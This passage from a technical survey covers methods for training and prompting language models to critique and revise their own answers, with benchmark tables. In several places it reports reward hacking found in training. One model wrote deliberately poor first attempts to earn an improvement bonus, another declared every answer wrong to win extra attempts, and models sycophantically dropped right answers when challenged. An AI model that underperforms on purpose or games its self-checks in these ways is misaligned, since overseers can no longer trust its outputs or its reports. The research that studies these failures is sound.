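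The two revisers fixed partly different problems. A global rewrite can change the whole approach and doesn't depend on the critic finding the right step, while a local revision keeps work that was already correct. An outcome reward model therefore chose among the draft and the two revisions, and this worked better than using either reviser alone. Including the draft also let the system keep a correct answer when both revisers had made it wrong.

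This method raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 13B model on GSM8K from 53% to 65%, cutting its errors by about a quarter. It also beat choosing the best of three independent solutions. That comparison is fairer than the one with a single draft because both methods produce three solutions, although the revisers had extra training. The result doesn't show how much the stepwise critic contributed, because a different critic made the final choice.

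Later work supports the emphasis on the final choice more than it supports the method of locating errors. GSM8K problems are easy, and critics trained on similar labels usually miss the first error in solutions to much harder problems.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Choosing among independent solutions needs no error location. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, divide its success into two parts:

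accuracy = coverage × conversion

Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, and conversion is the share of those problems for which the system submits a correct candidate. In one experiment, five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, then judged their own candidates. Of the 500 sets of three programs, 457 contained a correct one.

| Rule for choosing | Right submissions out of 500 |
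|---|---|
| The model judges | 376 |
| The model judges, with the first non-empty program as a fallback | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

Most of the judge's losses occurred when it did not return a usable choice, and a simple fallback fixed this at no extra cost. Running the public examples worked even better and cut the cost by 12 to 49%, depending on the model. In mathematics, the judge with a fallback chose the right answer in 186 of 292 sets and a majority vote did so in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. A critic should therefore have to outperform both the first answer and the cheapest available rule.

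### Steering the next step

A critic can also intervene before a solution is finished. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) places steering an unfinished solution and choosing among finished ones on a single scale, defined by how many steps the solver writes between checks. Checking after every step gives beam search, and checking only at the end gives best-of-N, the general form of best-of-8.

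In Li, Xu and colleagues' *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* (2024), search-trained critics choose the next action in a system called CR-Planner.

1. One critic decides whether to reason, write a search query or retrieve a document.
2. GPT-4o writes several candidate thoughts or queries, or a search engine supplies candidate documents.
3. Another critic, trained for that type of action, picks one.
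4. The system repeats this until it has an answer.

To train the critics, Li and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search on problems with known answers. They paired the highest-scoring action at a point in the tree with a lower-scoring alternative. Both actions follow the same prefix, so the critic learns to judge only the latest step, as progress scores are also meant to do.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. USACO has 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, and TheoremQA-Math has 206 questions that require theorems.

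| Method | USACO | TheoremQA-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10.1 | 39.8 |
| Chain of thought | 12.4 | 41.8 |
| CR-Planner without retrieval | 14.3 | not reported |
| CR-Planner | 17.6 | 53.4 |

Without retrieval, using critics to choose reasoning steps solved about six more USACO problems than an ordinary chain of thought. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because CR-Planner sampled several candidates at each step while the baselines wrote one solution. Steering can evidently be combined with repair, since accuracy reached 22.8% when a second method ran the finished program on test cases and had the model revise it.

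The critics helped GPT-4o more than they helped other solvers. On USACO, the gain was 7.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. Li and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4o produced the critics' training data. A critic may therefore need retraining when the solver changes.

In *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) guide a tree search with three critics, which score the value of a prefix, the correctness of a step and the whole solution. The search tries more continuations where the estimated value changes most from one step to the next. They report a rise from 57.8% to 92.0% on GSM8K, but their system also trains the solver on the best solutions it finds, so the critics account for only part of the gain.

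### Self-feedback and true feedback

Without a trained critic, a search can use the solver's own judgement. *A Study on Leveraging Search and Self-Feedback for Agent Reasoning* (K, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GSM8K with a tree search in which each node is a complete solution, revised from an earlier one using the model's criticism. One version used the answer key to decide when to stop and which answer to submit. The others ran up to ten rounds without the key and chose an answer from the tree by the rules below. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

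| Method | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 81.3 | 42.6 | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Search, random choice | 75.1 | 45.0 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Search, highest self-score | 77.6 | 46.9 | 85.4 | 68.5 |
| Search, majority vote | 88.3 | 60.8 | 90.5 | 78.6 |
| Search, answer key | 95.8 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 92.3 |

Selecting answers by the models' own scores was hardly better than choosing at random and often worse than not searching at all. The last row shows that the search had found many right answers, but the models couldn't identify them. A majority vote recovered some of them. The study doesn't compare this vote with one over independent solutions, so the tree itself may have added little.

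Self-feedback also failed on ToolTalk, which tests whether a model can call tools such as calendars and email on a user's behalf. The F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the tool calls, fell from 70.6 to 55.9 for Sonnet and from 63.8 to 60.5 for Haiku. The models often invented missing details, such as a password for a new account, and their feedback didn't identify these errors. A separate check on whether the user had supplied each detail raised Haiku's score to 66.3. It raised Sonnet's only to 63.2, below its score without search, and made the system ask users for information it already had.

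### Over-optimisation

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find a bad one that the critic wrongly scores highly. If a critic mistakenly gives 2% of bad candidates a top score, the chance that at least one gets it is 8% with 4 bad candidates, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will then favour these wrongly scored ones, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

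*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a lower bound on the chance that a search following only the top-scoring prefix picks a dead end. The bound rises with the number of dead ends and the noise in the critic's scores, and falls with the number of prefixes that can still succeed. A wider search isn't always worse, because more candidates also bring more good prefixes. Hard problems have few good prefixes, so steering is riskiest on those problems.

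The risk also grows with the length of the solution. If a search has a 3% chance of losing its last good prefix at each step, it loses it 26% of the time over 10 steps and 60% over 30. Keeping several prefixes helps, because the search then fails only when every prefix it keeps is a dead end.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect with critics trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates independent solutions without a critic. The table gives beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling on MATH for DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points.

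| Problem difficulty | 1 complete solution | 32 complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Search had an advantage in computation, because it generated eight candidates per path at each step to produce the same number of finished solutions. But coverage counts a problem as solved if any solution is right, which favours independent samples because they are varied. A user with 32 solutions would still need a way to choose one, and the gap in final accuracy could be much smaller than the gap in coverage.

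To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by a second critic, which estimates the value of each prefix. In 77 to 89% of them, the search produced at least one prefix that could still succeed but discarded every such prefix. They identified these prefixes with rollouts, so some may have contained an error that a rollout happened to overcome.

The problem is milder when measured by final accuracy. Joo and Klabjan compared best-of-N with critic-guided beam search on 500 MATH problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter critic and the same number of parallel solutions for each method. They also tested a remedy that avoids keeping overly similar prefixes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

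| Solver and number of solutions | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The remedy relies on the idea that a critic tends to make the same mistake on similar prefixes. It chooses the set of prefixes with the highest value of:

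sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities)

B sets the strength of the penalty, and the second sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each prefix with itself. Two identical prefixes have a similarity sum of 4, and two unrelated prefixes have a sum of 2. With B = 0.5, two identical prefixes that both score 0.90 have a total of 1.80 − 1.00 = 0.80. Two unrelated prefixes that score 0.90 and 0.80 have a total of 1.70 − 0.71 = 0.99, so the search keeps the unrelated pair.

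Joo and Klabjan report average relative improvements of 17 to 35% over ordinary beam search, but small sets of AIME problems with very low starting scores inflate these figures. On MATH, the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The remedy limits the damage from shared mistakes but doesn't make the critic more accurate.

More elaborate search doesn't solve the problem either. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested several kinds of tree search with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, using its companion process reward model as the critic. None beat best-of-N, though they used more compute. The critic estimated the value of partial solutions poorly and became less reliable as they grew longer. Best-of-N avoids part of this problem because it scores only complete solutions.

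Steering with a critic is safer in formal proofs because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof whatever score the critic gives it. In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, a critic that guides the search for proofs in the language Lean raised the prover's success rate from 59.4% to 65.9%. A bad score can still waste search time or cause the search to miss a good path.

### Revision against parallel sampling

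A fair test of revision compares it with independent solutions that use the same amount of compute. Yang and colleagues counted every call, including critiques and judging. They gave revision and judging the same token limit, four times that of a single answer, although actual use differed. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 competition mathematics problems, with one answer from a stronger model for comparison.

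| Method | Right answers | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Critique, then revise | 48 | $0.096 |
| Vote over three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Choose from three answers with the model as judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Each additional right answer cost about $1.25 to $1.40 with all three methods, so none was clearly more cost-effective. Paying for the stronger model worked better than all three at these prices. One of the two right answers gained by revision came from repairing a mistake, and the other replaced an empty response. Qwen3-Next 80B, the only other model that ran revision, lost one right answer and gained none.

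Revision did worse where actions had lasting effects. Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in simulated apps without review, but 55 when it reviewed its own work every two steps. Unlike a bad paragraph of mathematics, which a program can discard, an action in an app can't always be undone.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result for reasoning questions. With Qwen3 30B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, repeated refinement beat a vote over parallel answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. This comparison used one model, which was not trained in long reasoning, and budgets much smaller than the 131,072 tokens Yang and colleagues allowed for a single mathematics answer.

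Budget size could explain some of the disagreement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided a fixed number of tokens among different numbers of attempts and found that parallel attempts help only once each has enough tokens to make progress. Splitting a small budget may leave every attempt too short. Newer models also gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. The study counted a success if any attempt was right, so the benefit would be even smaller in practice.

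Revision may help on problems that a solver almost never gets right. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation. A solver with a 1% chance of success needs about 69 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one right answer. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) proves that plain best-of-N is not optimal under its assumptions, and that methods that use the scores of earlier attempts to guide later ones have a different theoretical limit from parallel methods. Any advantage from this guidance depends on how useful the scores are.

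In both direct comparisons, the model revised its own work without a search-trained critic, so they don't show whether a better critic would change the result. GLoRe's comparison with three independent solutions comes closest to testing this, but it used an old model and easy problems.

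## Training a model to revise its own answers

Instead of relying on a prompt or a separate critic, developers can train the model itself to write better second attempts.

### Imitating corrections

The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning on examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried two versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on problems from MATH. In STaR, they had the model answer and then revise, and trained it on the conversations in which a wrong answer became right. In Pair-SFT, they trained it on its own wrong answers, each paired with a right one.

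They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change correct answers. The table gives percentages on 500 test problems. The last row shows SCoRe, the method they proposed instead. The last two columns again come from the published transition counts.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Breakage rate b | Repair rate f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 9.7 |
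| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 |
| STaR, with right pairs added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| Pair-SFT, with right pairs added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 14.5 |

Every STaR training example changes the first answer, so the model learned to change right answers too. Adding pairs in which both answers were right prevented most of these harmful changes but halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, after these pairs were added, none of the 500 problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues call this failure to revise "behaviour collapse". The fine-tuned models often copied their first answer without any edits.

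The other problem is that a model's mistakes change as it trains. Pair-SFT made the model better at correcting the original model's first answers but worse at correcting those it wrote after training. Pair-SFT likewise raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when Gemini revised its own answers to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

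### SCoRe

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch between the mistakes a model trains on and the ones it makes, because the model always practises on its current mistakes. But the model can still collapse into repeating its first answer. On the training problems, it can earn the full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the model changed its answer less and less often.

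SCoRe makes repetition a less attractive solution. Let r(y₁) and r(y₂) be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The first stage of training maximises this quantity:

r(y₂) − β × distance of the first attempts from the original model's

The distance is a KL divergence, which is zero when the trained and original models give every possible text the same probability. A large β keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so the model can increase its reward only by writing a better second attempt.

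The second stage trains both attempts, with a weaker penalty for drifting. The first attempt earns r(y₁), and the second earns its own reward plus a bonus for improvement:

second reward = r(y₂) + α × (r(y₂) − r(y₁))

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. If α is 2, the model's reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

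On MATH, the trained model gained 4.4 points between attempts, or 22 problems out of 500. The untrained model had lost 11.2 points, so the paper's headline improvement is 15.6 points. Nearly all of it came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, corrections contributed more. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, and the model fixed 32% of its wrong programs, compared with 17% before training.

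Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the results on MATH.

| Version | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| No improvement bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt only | 61.8 | 59.4 |

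The bonus accounts for nine problems and the first stage for fifteen, so both effects are small on a test of this size. All these results come from 2024 models and a single round of revision.

### A weak first answer

A bonus for improvement can also reward a wrong first answer. With α at 2, the rewards for both attempts add up to 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers. If training credits the whole conversation with that total, the model earns the most by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns of this problem when the reward is only the difference between attempts. SCoRe avoids it by scoring each attempt separately and penalising drift, although the 2025 paper reports that small models struggle with the penalty.

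*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart. After its first attempt, the model was given the image its code had drawn, or the error message, and revised the code. The score is a percentage that measures how well the generated chart matches the original in text, colours, layout and chart type.

| Reward for the conversation | First code runs | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
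|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score only | 91.8 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| Second score, plus 0.1 for any improvement | 64.5 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 0.3 |

The first row shows the collapse again. In the second row, 87.5% of charts improved, but the model was earning the bonus by writing very poor first attempts. The second score rose slightly, so a test of final answers alone would have missed the problem. A high repair rate is therefore a good sign only if first-round accuracy has held up.

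Tang and colleagues solved this by having the model write one first attempt and then several revisions of it. The revisions were compared only with one another, and the first attempt was not trained, so the model gained nothing from a bad first attempt. A second stage then trained both attempts together. The resulting model's revisions improved 12.1% of charts and made 8.2% worse, and its two attempts scored 83.7 and 86.0.

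*REVES* (2026) also trains on one revision at a time. It takes failed answers from conversations that later succeeded and makes each one a separate revision exercise. The paper criticizes ordinary multi-turn training for giving every turn the same credit, even though some wrong answers are much closer to being right than others.

### RISE

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came out two months before SCoRe and describes a method called RISE. RISE still uses supervised training, but the mistakes the model learns to correct come from its own attempts.

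1. The current model attempts a problem several times in a row, and a fixed prompt after each attempt asks it to correct its answer.
2. For each turn, a stronger model writes a better answer, or the model itself writes 16 and a program picks the best.
3. The model trains on the better answers, with its own earlier attempts in the context. Answers with higher rewards count for more.
4. The improved model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

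At inference time, the model always revises for five turns, even if its answer is already right, so it never has to decide whether to stop. A majority vote then picks one of the five answers. The fair comparison is a majority vote over five independent answers from the same model. These are percentages on GSM8K.

| Model | Source of better answers | One answer | Five independent answers | Five successive answers |
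|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stronger model | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Stronger model | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Itself | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

Revision beat independent attempts only when a stronger model had supplied the better answers. The stronger model's knowledge can't explain all of that gain, because Llama 2 reached only 34.0% after five turns when it trained on that model's correct answers without the earlier attempts. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of training without a stronger model, and they expect that it would take several more to overtake the vote among independent attempts.

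### Training on wrong steps

SCoRe and RISE train a model to rewrite whole answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to correct a single step while it is still writing the answer. A step can be an ordinary solution step, an error-detection step that rejects the step before it, or a corrected step that replaces the rejected one.

Both stages of training use preference pairs, which make one continuation more probable and another less so. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one after a correct prefix. For the inequality, it would learn to prefer (x + 2)² < 20 to (x + 2)² < 16 after step 1.

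In the second stage, the prefix already contains the wrong step, and the model learns to prefer correcting it to continuing the faulty solution. In one pair, the preferred continuation is a phrase that flags the mistake, followed by (x + 2)² < 20, and the rejected one is the faulty solution's next step, x + 2 < 4. There are 8,416 such pairs. A second version adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error between the flag and the fix.

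The researchers trained seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested them on MATH, GSM8K, GK2023 (385 questions from Chinese university entrance exams) and OCW (272 undergraduate science questions). The table gives the average gain over the same models without this training, in percentage points.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages | Both stages, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
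| MATH | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| GK2023 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| OCW | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

On MATH, most of the gain came from the first stage, which contains no corrections. Correction training added more on OCW, but the 2.5-point gain there amounts to about seven questions. The two stages depend on each other. A version of Qwen2 7B trained without the first stage scored 53.1% on MATH, below the 53.9% it scored before any of this training.

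Flagging more errors didn't make a model more accurate. After training with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 50% and 55% of its wrong steps, but its accuracy on MATH fell from 50.4% to 48.5% and 48.7%, respectively. With the new method, it flagged only 33%, and its accuracy rose to 51.0%. All seven models were trained on one fixed set of mistakes, so they may also have the mismatch that hampered Pair-SFT.

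### Surrender to criticism

When a user asks "are you sure?", a model may abandon a right answer even though the user has given no reason to doubt it. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that after criticism, Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, went from right to wrong on 7.0% of a set of biology questions and from wrong to right on only 4.7%.

How much a model can write before it answers seems to affect how well it revises. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, challenges containing no information made models abandon right answers but didn't get them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such challenges can prompt useful corrections if the model can reason first. Reasoning can uncover errors like arithmetic slips, though it can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

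Xu and colleagues trained models to withstand such challenges. In each training conversation, the model answers a science question and receives a reply that disagrees, agrees or neutrally asks it to check. The program picks the reply's tone at random, so the tone doesn't indicate whether the first answer was right. The model then answers again, and its reward depends on both answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
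|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Correcting a wrong answer gets a higher reward than keeping a right one, so using these rewards to train the first answer would also encourage the model to get it wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the training mainly to the second answer. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to try a new answer. When they raised this penalty to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones.

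They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The next table shows how much each part of the method added for the larger model, as average percentages of all questions.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 45.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
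| Reward for the final answer only | 44.9 | 45.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Reward for each transition | 45.9 | 50.1 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Tuned reward weights | 46.1 | 51.2 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| More weight on the second answer | 46.6 | 53.0 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Separate model picks the final option | 46.6 | 55.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 |

When only the final answer was rewarded, accuracy barely moved, but the transition counts show that the model changed its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. When the two kinds of change were rewarded separately, they no longer increased together. By the fifth row, the model corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers as before training and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

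The result in the last row is harder to credit to this training, because another model of the same size, trained separately, reads the answers from the conversation, reasons briefly and picks an option. Adding this model raised the total gain but also made the system abandon more right answers than the untrained model did. Without the extra model, the method still beat the best rival, which averaged 48.9%. The full system raised the smaller model's accuracy after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5%.

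### Repairing failed search trees

A model can't learn through reinforcement learning from a problem on which every attempt fails, because no attempt is better than the rest. *CATPO* (Singh, Dahiya and Goyal, 2026) uses self-criticism to make such problems usable for training. The system builds a tree for each problem, with up to eight continuations at each of three levels. A program checks the final answers, and each earlier step gets the average reward of the steps below it. If almost every answer is wrong, the system repairs the tree.

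1. It searches from the top for the first point at which all the continuations fail.
2. The model reads the partial solution and writes a critique of the error.
3. The model reads the critique and writes four corrected continuations.
4. The program checks these, adds them to the tree as new branches and recalculates the rewards.

Suppose all eight continuations from a point have failed, and then two of four new ones succeed. The average reward at that point rises from 0 to 2/12, or about 0.17. Each continuation's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by average × (1 − average). Every advantage was zero before the new continuations; now the two successes get +6.0 and the ten failures get −1.2.

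The system also gives more weight to trees that offer more to learn from:

weight ∝ p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ²)

Here p is the share of right answers, and ρ is the correlation between the model's probability for each step and that step's reward. A tree gets little weight if nearly all its answers agree or if the model's probabilities already track the rewards.

In a trial on trees from MATH problems, repair raised this score for 88.1% of the failed ones. But the search for the failing point may not find the first error. If every answer in a tree is wrong, all the opening steps have a reward of zero, so the search stops at the top wherever the mistake is. The critique then has to locate the mistake, and Singh and colleagues did not check whether the critiques were right.

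They trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and measured the accuracy of single answers. The average covers four tests, of which the table shows two.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.8 | 67.9 | 32.7 |
| Trees without repair or weighting | 16.8 | 70.7 | 35.6 |
| CATPO | 20.3 | 71.8 | 37.5 |

The ordinary method wrote eight answers per problem, while a full tree contains 512, so only the last two rows make a fair comparison. They differ by 1.9 points, but Singh and colleagues never tested repair without the weighting, so the share due to self-criticism is unknown. The corrected branches also enter the tree as ordinary continuations, so the model learns to write the right step the first time rather than to revise a wrong one.

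### Comparison with training on first answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers is simpler than any of these methods and already improves accuracy a lot. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made the most useful comparison in *PAG*, training the same models in four ways. In their own method, also called PAG, the model writes a check of its first answer and revises only if the check finds an error. It receives separate rewards for correct answers and correct verdicts. The table gives first and final accuracy in percent. The Qwen2.5 7B results are averages over four mathematics tests, and the other two columns show results on MATH.

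| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| One answer | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two answers | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

For the smallest model, ordinary training raised the first answer's score by 8.4 points. PAG's final answer, which came after a check and sometimes a second attempt, scored only 3.6 points higher. For two of the three models, SCoRe did no better than plain training on two answers. Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild SCoRe because its code is not public, so their version may be weaker than the original.

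The other studies suggest gains of similar size. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, SCoRe's second answers scored 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems, than the first answers of a model trained on one attempt. On charts, Tang and colleagues' final model scored 84.8 after a revision, while the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 84.3 in one attempt. Four attempts raised the score to 86.5.

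PAG's figures also show that, of the four jobs, fixing wrong answers remains difficult. After training, the smallest model had become fairly good at noticing errors. It accepted 91% of its right answers and flagged 66% of its wrong ones, so it correctly flagged errors on about 25% of all problems. Given the net gain of 3.0 points, it fixed between an eighth and a third of these errors, depending on how many right answers it spoiled.

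Training the model to check its answers as well as produce them introduced another form of collapse. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues let the reward for the second answer count towards the model's verdict on the first. The model then called every answer wrong, because that always gave it another attempt. The researchers prevented this by rewarding each turn only for its own result.

Revision should also beat a vote over the same number of answers. With 32 answers per problem, Kumar and colleagues gained 7.4 points by voting over independent answers and 10.5 points by writing 16 answers and revising each once. Jiang and colleagues found that eight answers with one revision each beat a vote over 64 independent answers. These results favour revision, but neither study reports a vote over answers from a model trained only on first attempts. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, such a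 model's first answers scored 1.8 points higher than SCoRe's.

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained on single answers as good at solving problems but poor at revising, with a tendency to repeat the same answer when a user asks them to try again. *DRIFT* (2026) compares training on single answers with training on several turns, using conversations in which the model is told that its answer was wrong. On problems like those in MATH, training on single answers did nearly as well, mainly because the first answers were better. Outside mathematics, it brought little gain, while training on several turns helped substantially. Some of that advantage came from guessing by elimination on multiple-choice questions.

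## Training a model to backtrack while it reasons

Most of the methods so far let a model finish an answer before revising it. Developers can also train a model to backtrack within a single chain of thought. The model can learn by imitating recorded searches that include dead ends, or through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, which strengthens any backtracking that leads to them. Many systems use imitation first and then reinforcement learning.

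Ordinary text contains few examples of backtracking for a model to imitate. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) gives the example of proving that no positive integers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A solver might first compare the remainders of both sides after division by 2. The right side is even, but the left side is also even if a and b are both odd, so there is no contradiction. The solver goes back and tries 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b can't both be multiples of 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0. A textbook would print only the argument with 3 and omit the failed attempt with 2.

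### Searches written out as text

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 74, 24, 36 and 44 can reach a target of 18 with 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

For *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had programs search 500,000 such puzzles with 12 simple strategies and record every move. In the record for this puzzle, the program subtracts 44 from 74, tries combinations of 24, 36 and 30, then goes back to a different set of numbers. Only 57% of the searches found a solution.

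They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these records, and an identical model on only the direct solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. On puzzles with new inputs, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% and the other solved 25.7%, even though the searches contained far fewer correct solutions. But the model trained on searches could write thousands of tokens and got credit if a correct solution appeared anywhere in them, while the other model had one short attempt.

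Gandhi and colleagues then trained the searching model further in two alternative ways. Training on its own successes added about five points, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches added about six. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a set of puzzles that the programs had failed to solve when producing the training data. They also solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve, so they had learned to do more than copy the programs.

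### A marker for going back

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught models only when to backtrack and left the rest to a program. Half of their 500,000 Countdown examples were correct solutions. Each of the others contained the start of a correct solution, one wrong step and a special "backtrack" marker. The wrong step was a dead end, a false calculation or the use of an unavailable number. The models weren't trained to predict the tokens of the wrong step, so they learned to reject such steps without learning to write them.

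For each puzzle, the program samples N continuations from the model and sets aside those that contain the marker. It moves some of these back one step and has the model try again, for up to b rounds. It then returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity under the model. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Llama 3.2 1B solved.

| Training examples | Method of answering | Solved |
|---|---|---|
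| Correct solutions only | One answer | 28.6 |
| Correct solutions only, with an outcome reward model | Best of 8 | 41.3 |
| Correct solutions only, with an outcome reward model | Best of 32 | 25.6 |
| With backtracking examples | One answer | 28.9 |
| With backtracking examples | N = 32, no steps back | 70.7 |
| With backtracking examples | N = 32, one round of steps back | 73.5 |

Training on backtracking examples hardly changed the model's answers when it was sampled only once. Nearly all the gain came from sampling 32 continuations and discarding those the model had marked as wrong, while backtracking itself added only three points. The error marker therefore worked mainly as a built-in critic. It was also more reliable than the separate reward model, whose choices got worse as the number of candidates grew.

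Further rounds of backtracking added little because the new attempts resembled the old ones. The larger Llama 3.2 3B did worse than the 1B model, at 64.1%. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1B model on the correct solutions the search had found. After one round of this, the model could solve most of these puzzles without backtracking, and its single answers were nearly as accurate as the search.

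### Mistakes in the pretraining data

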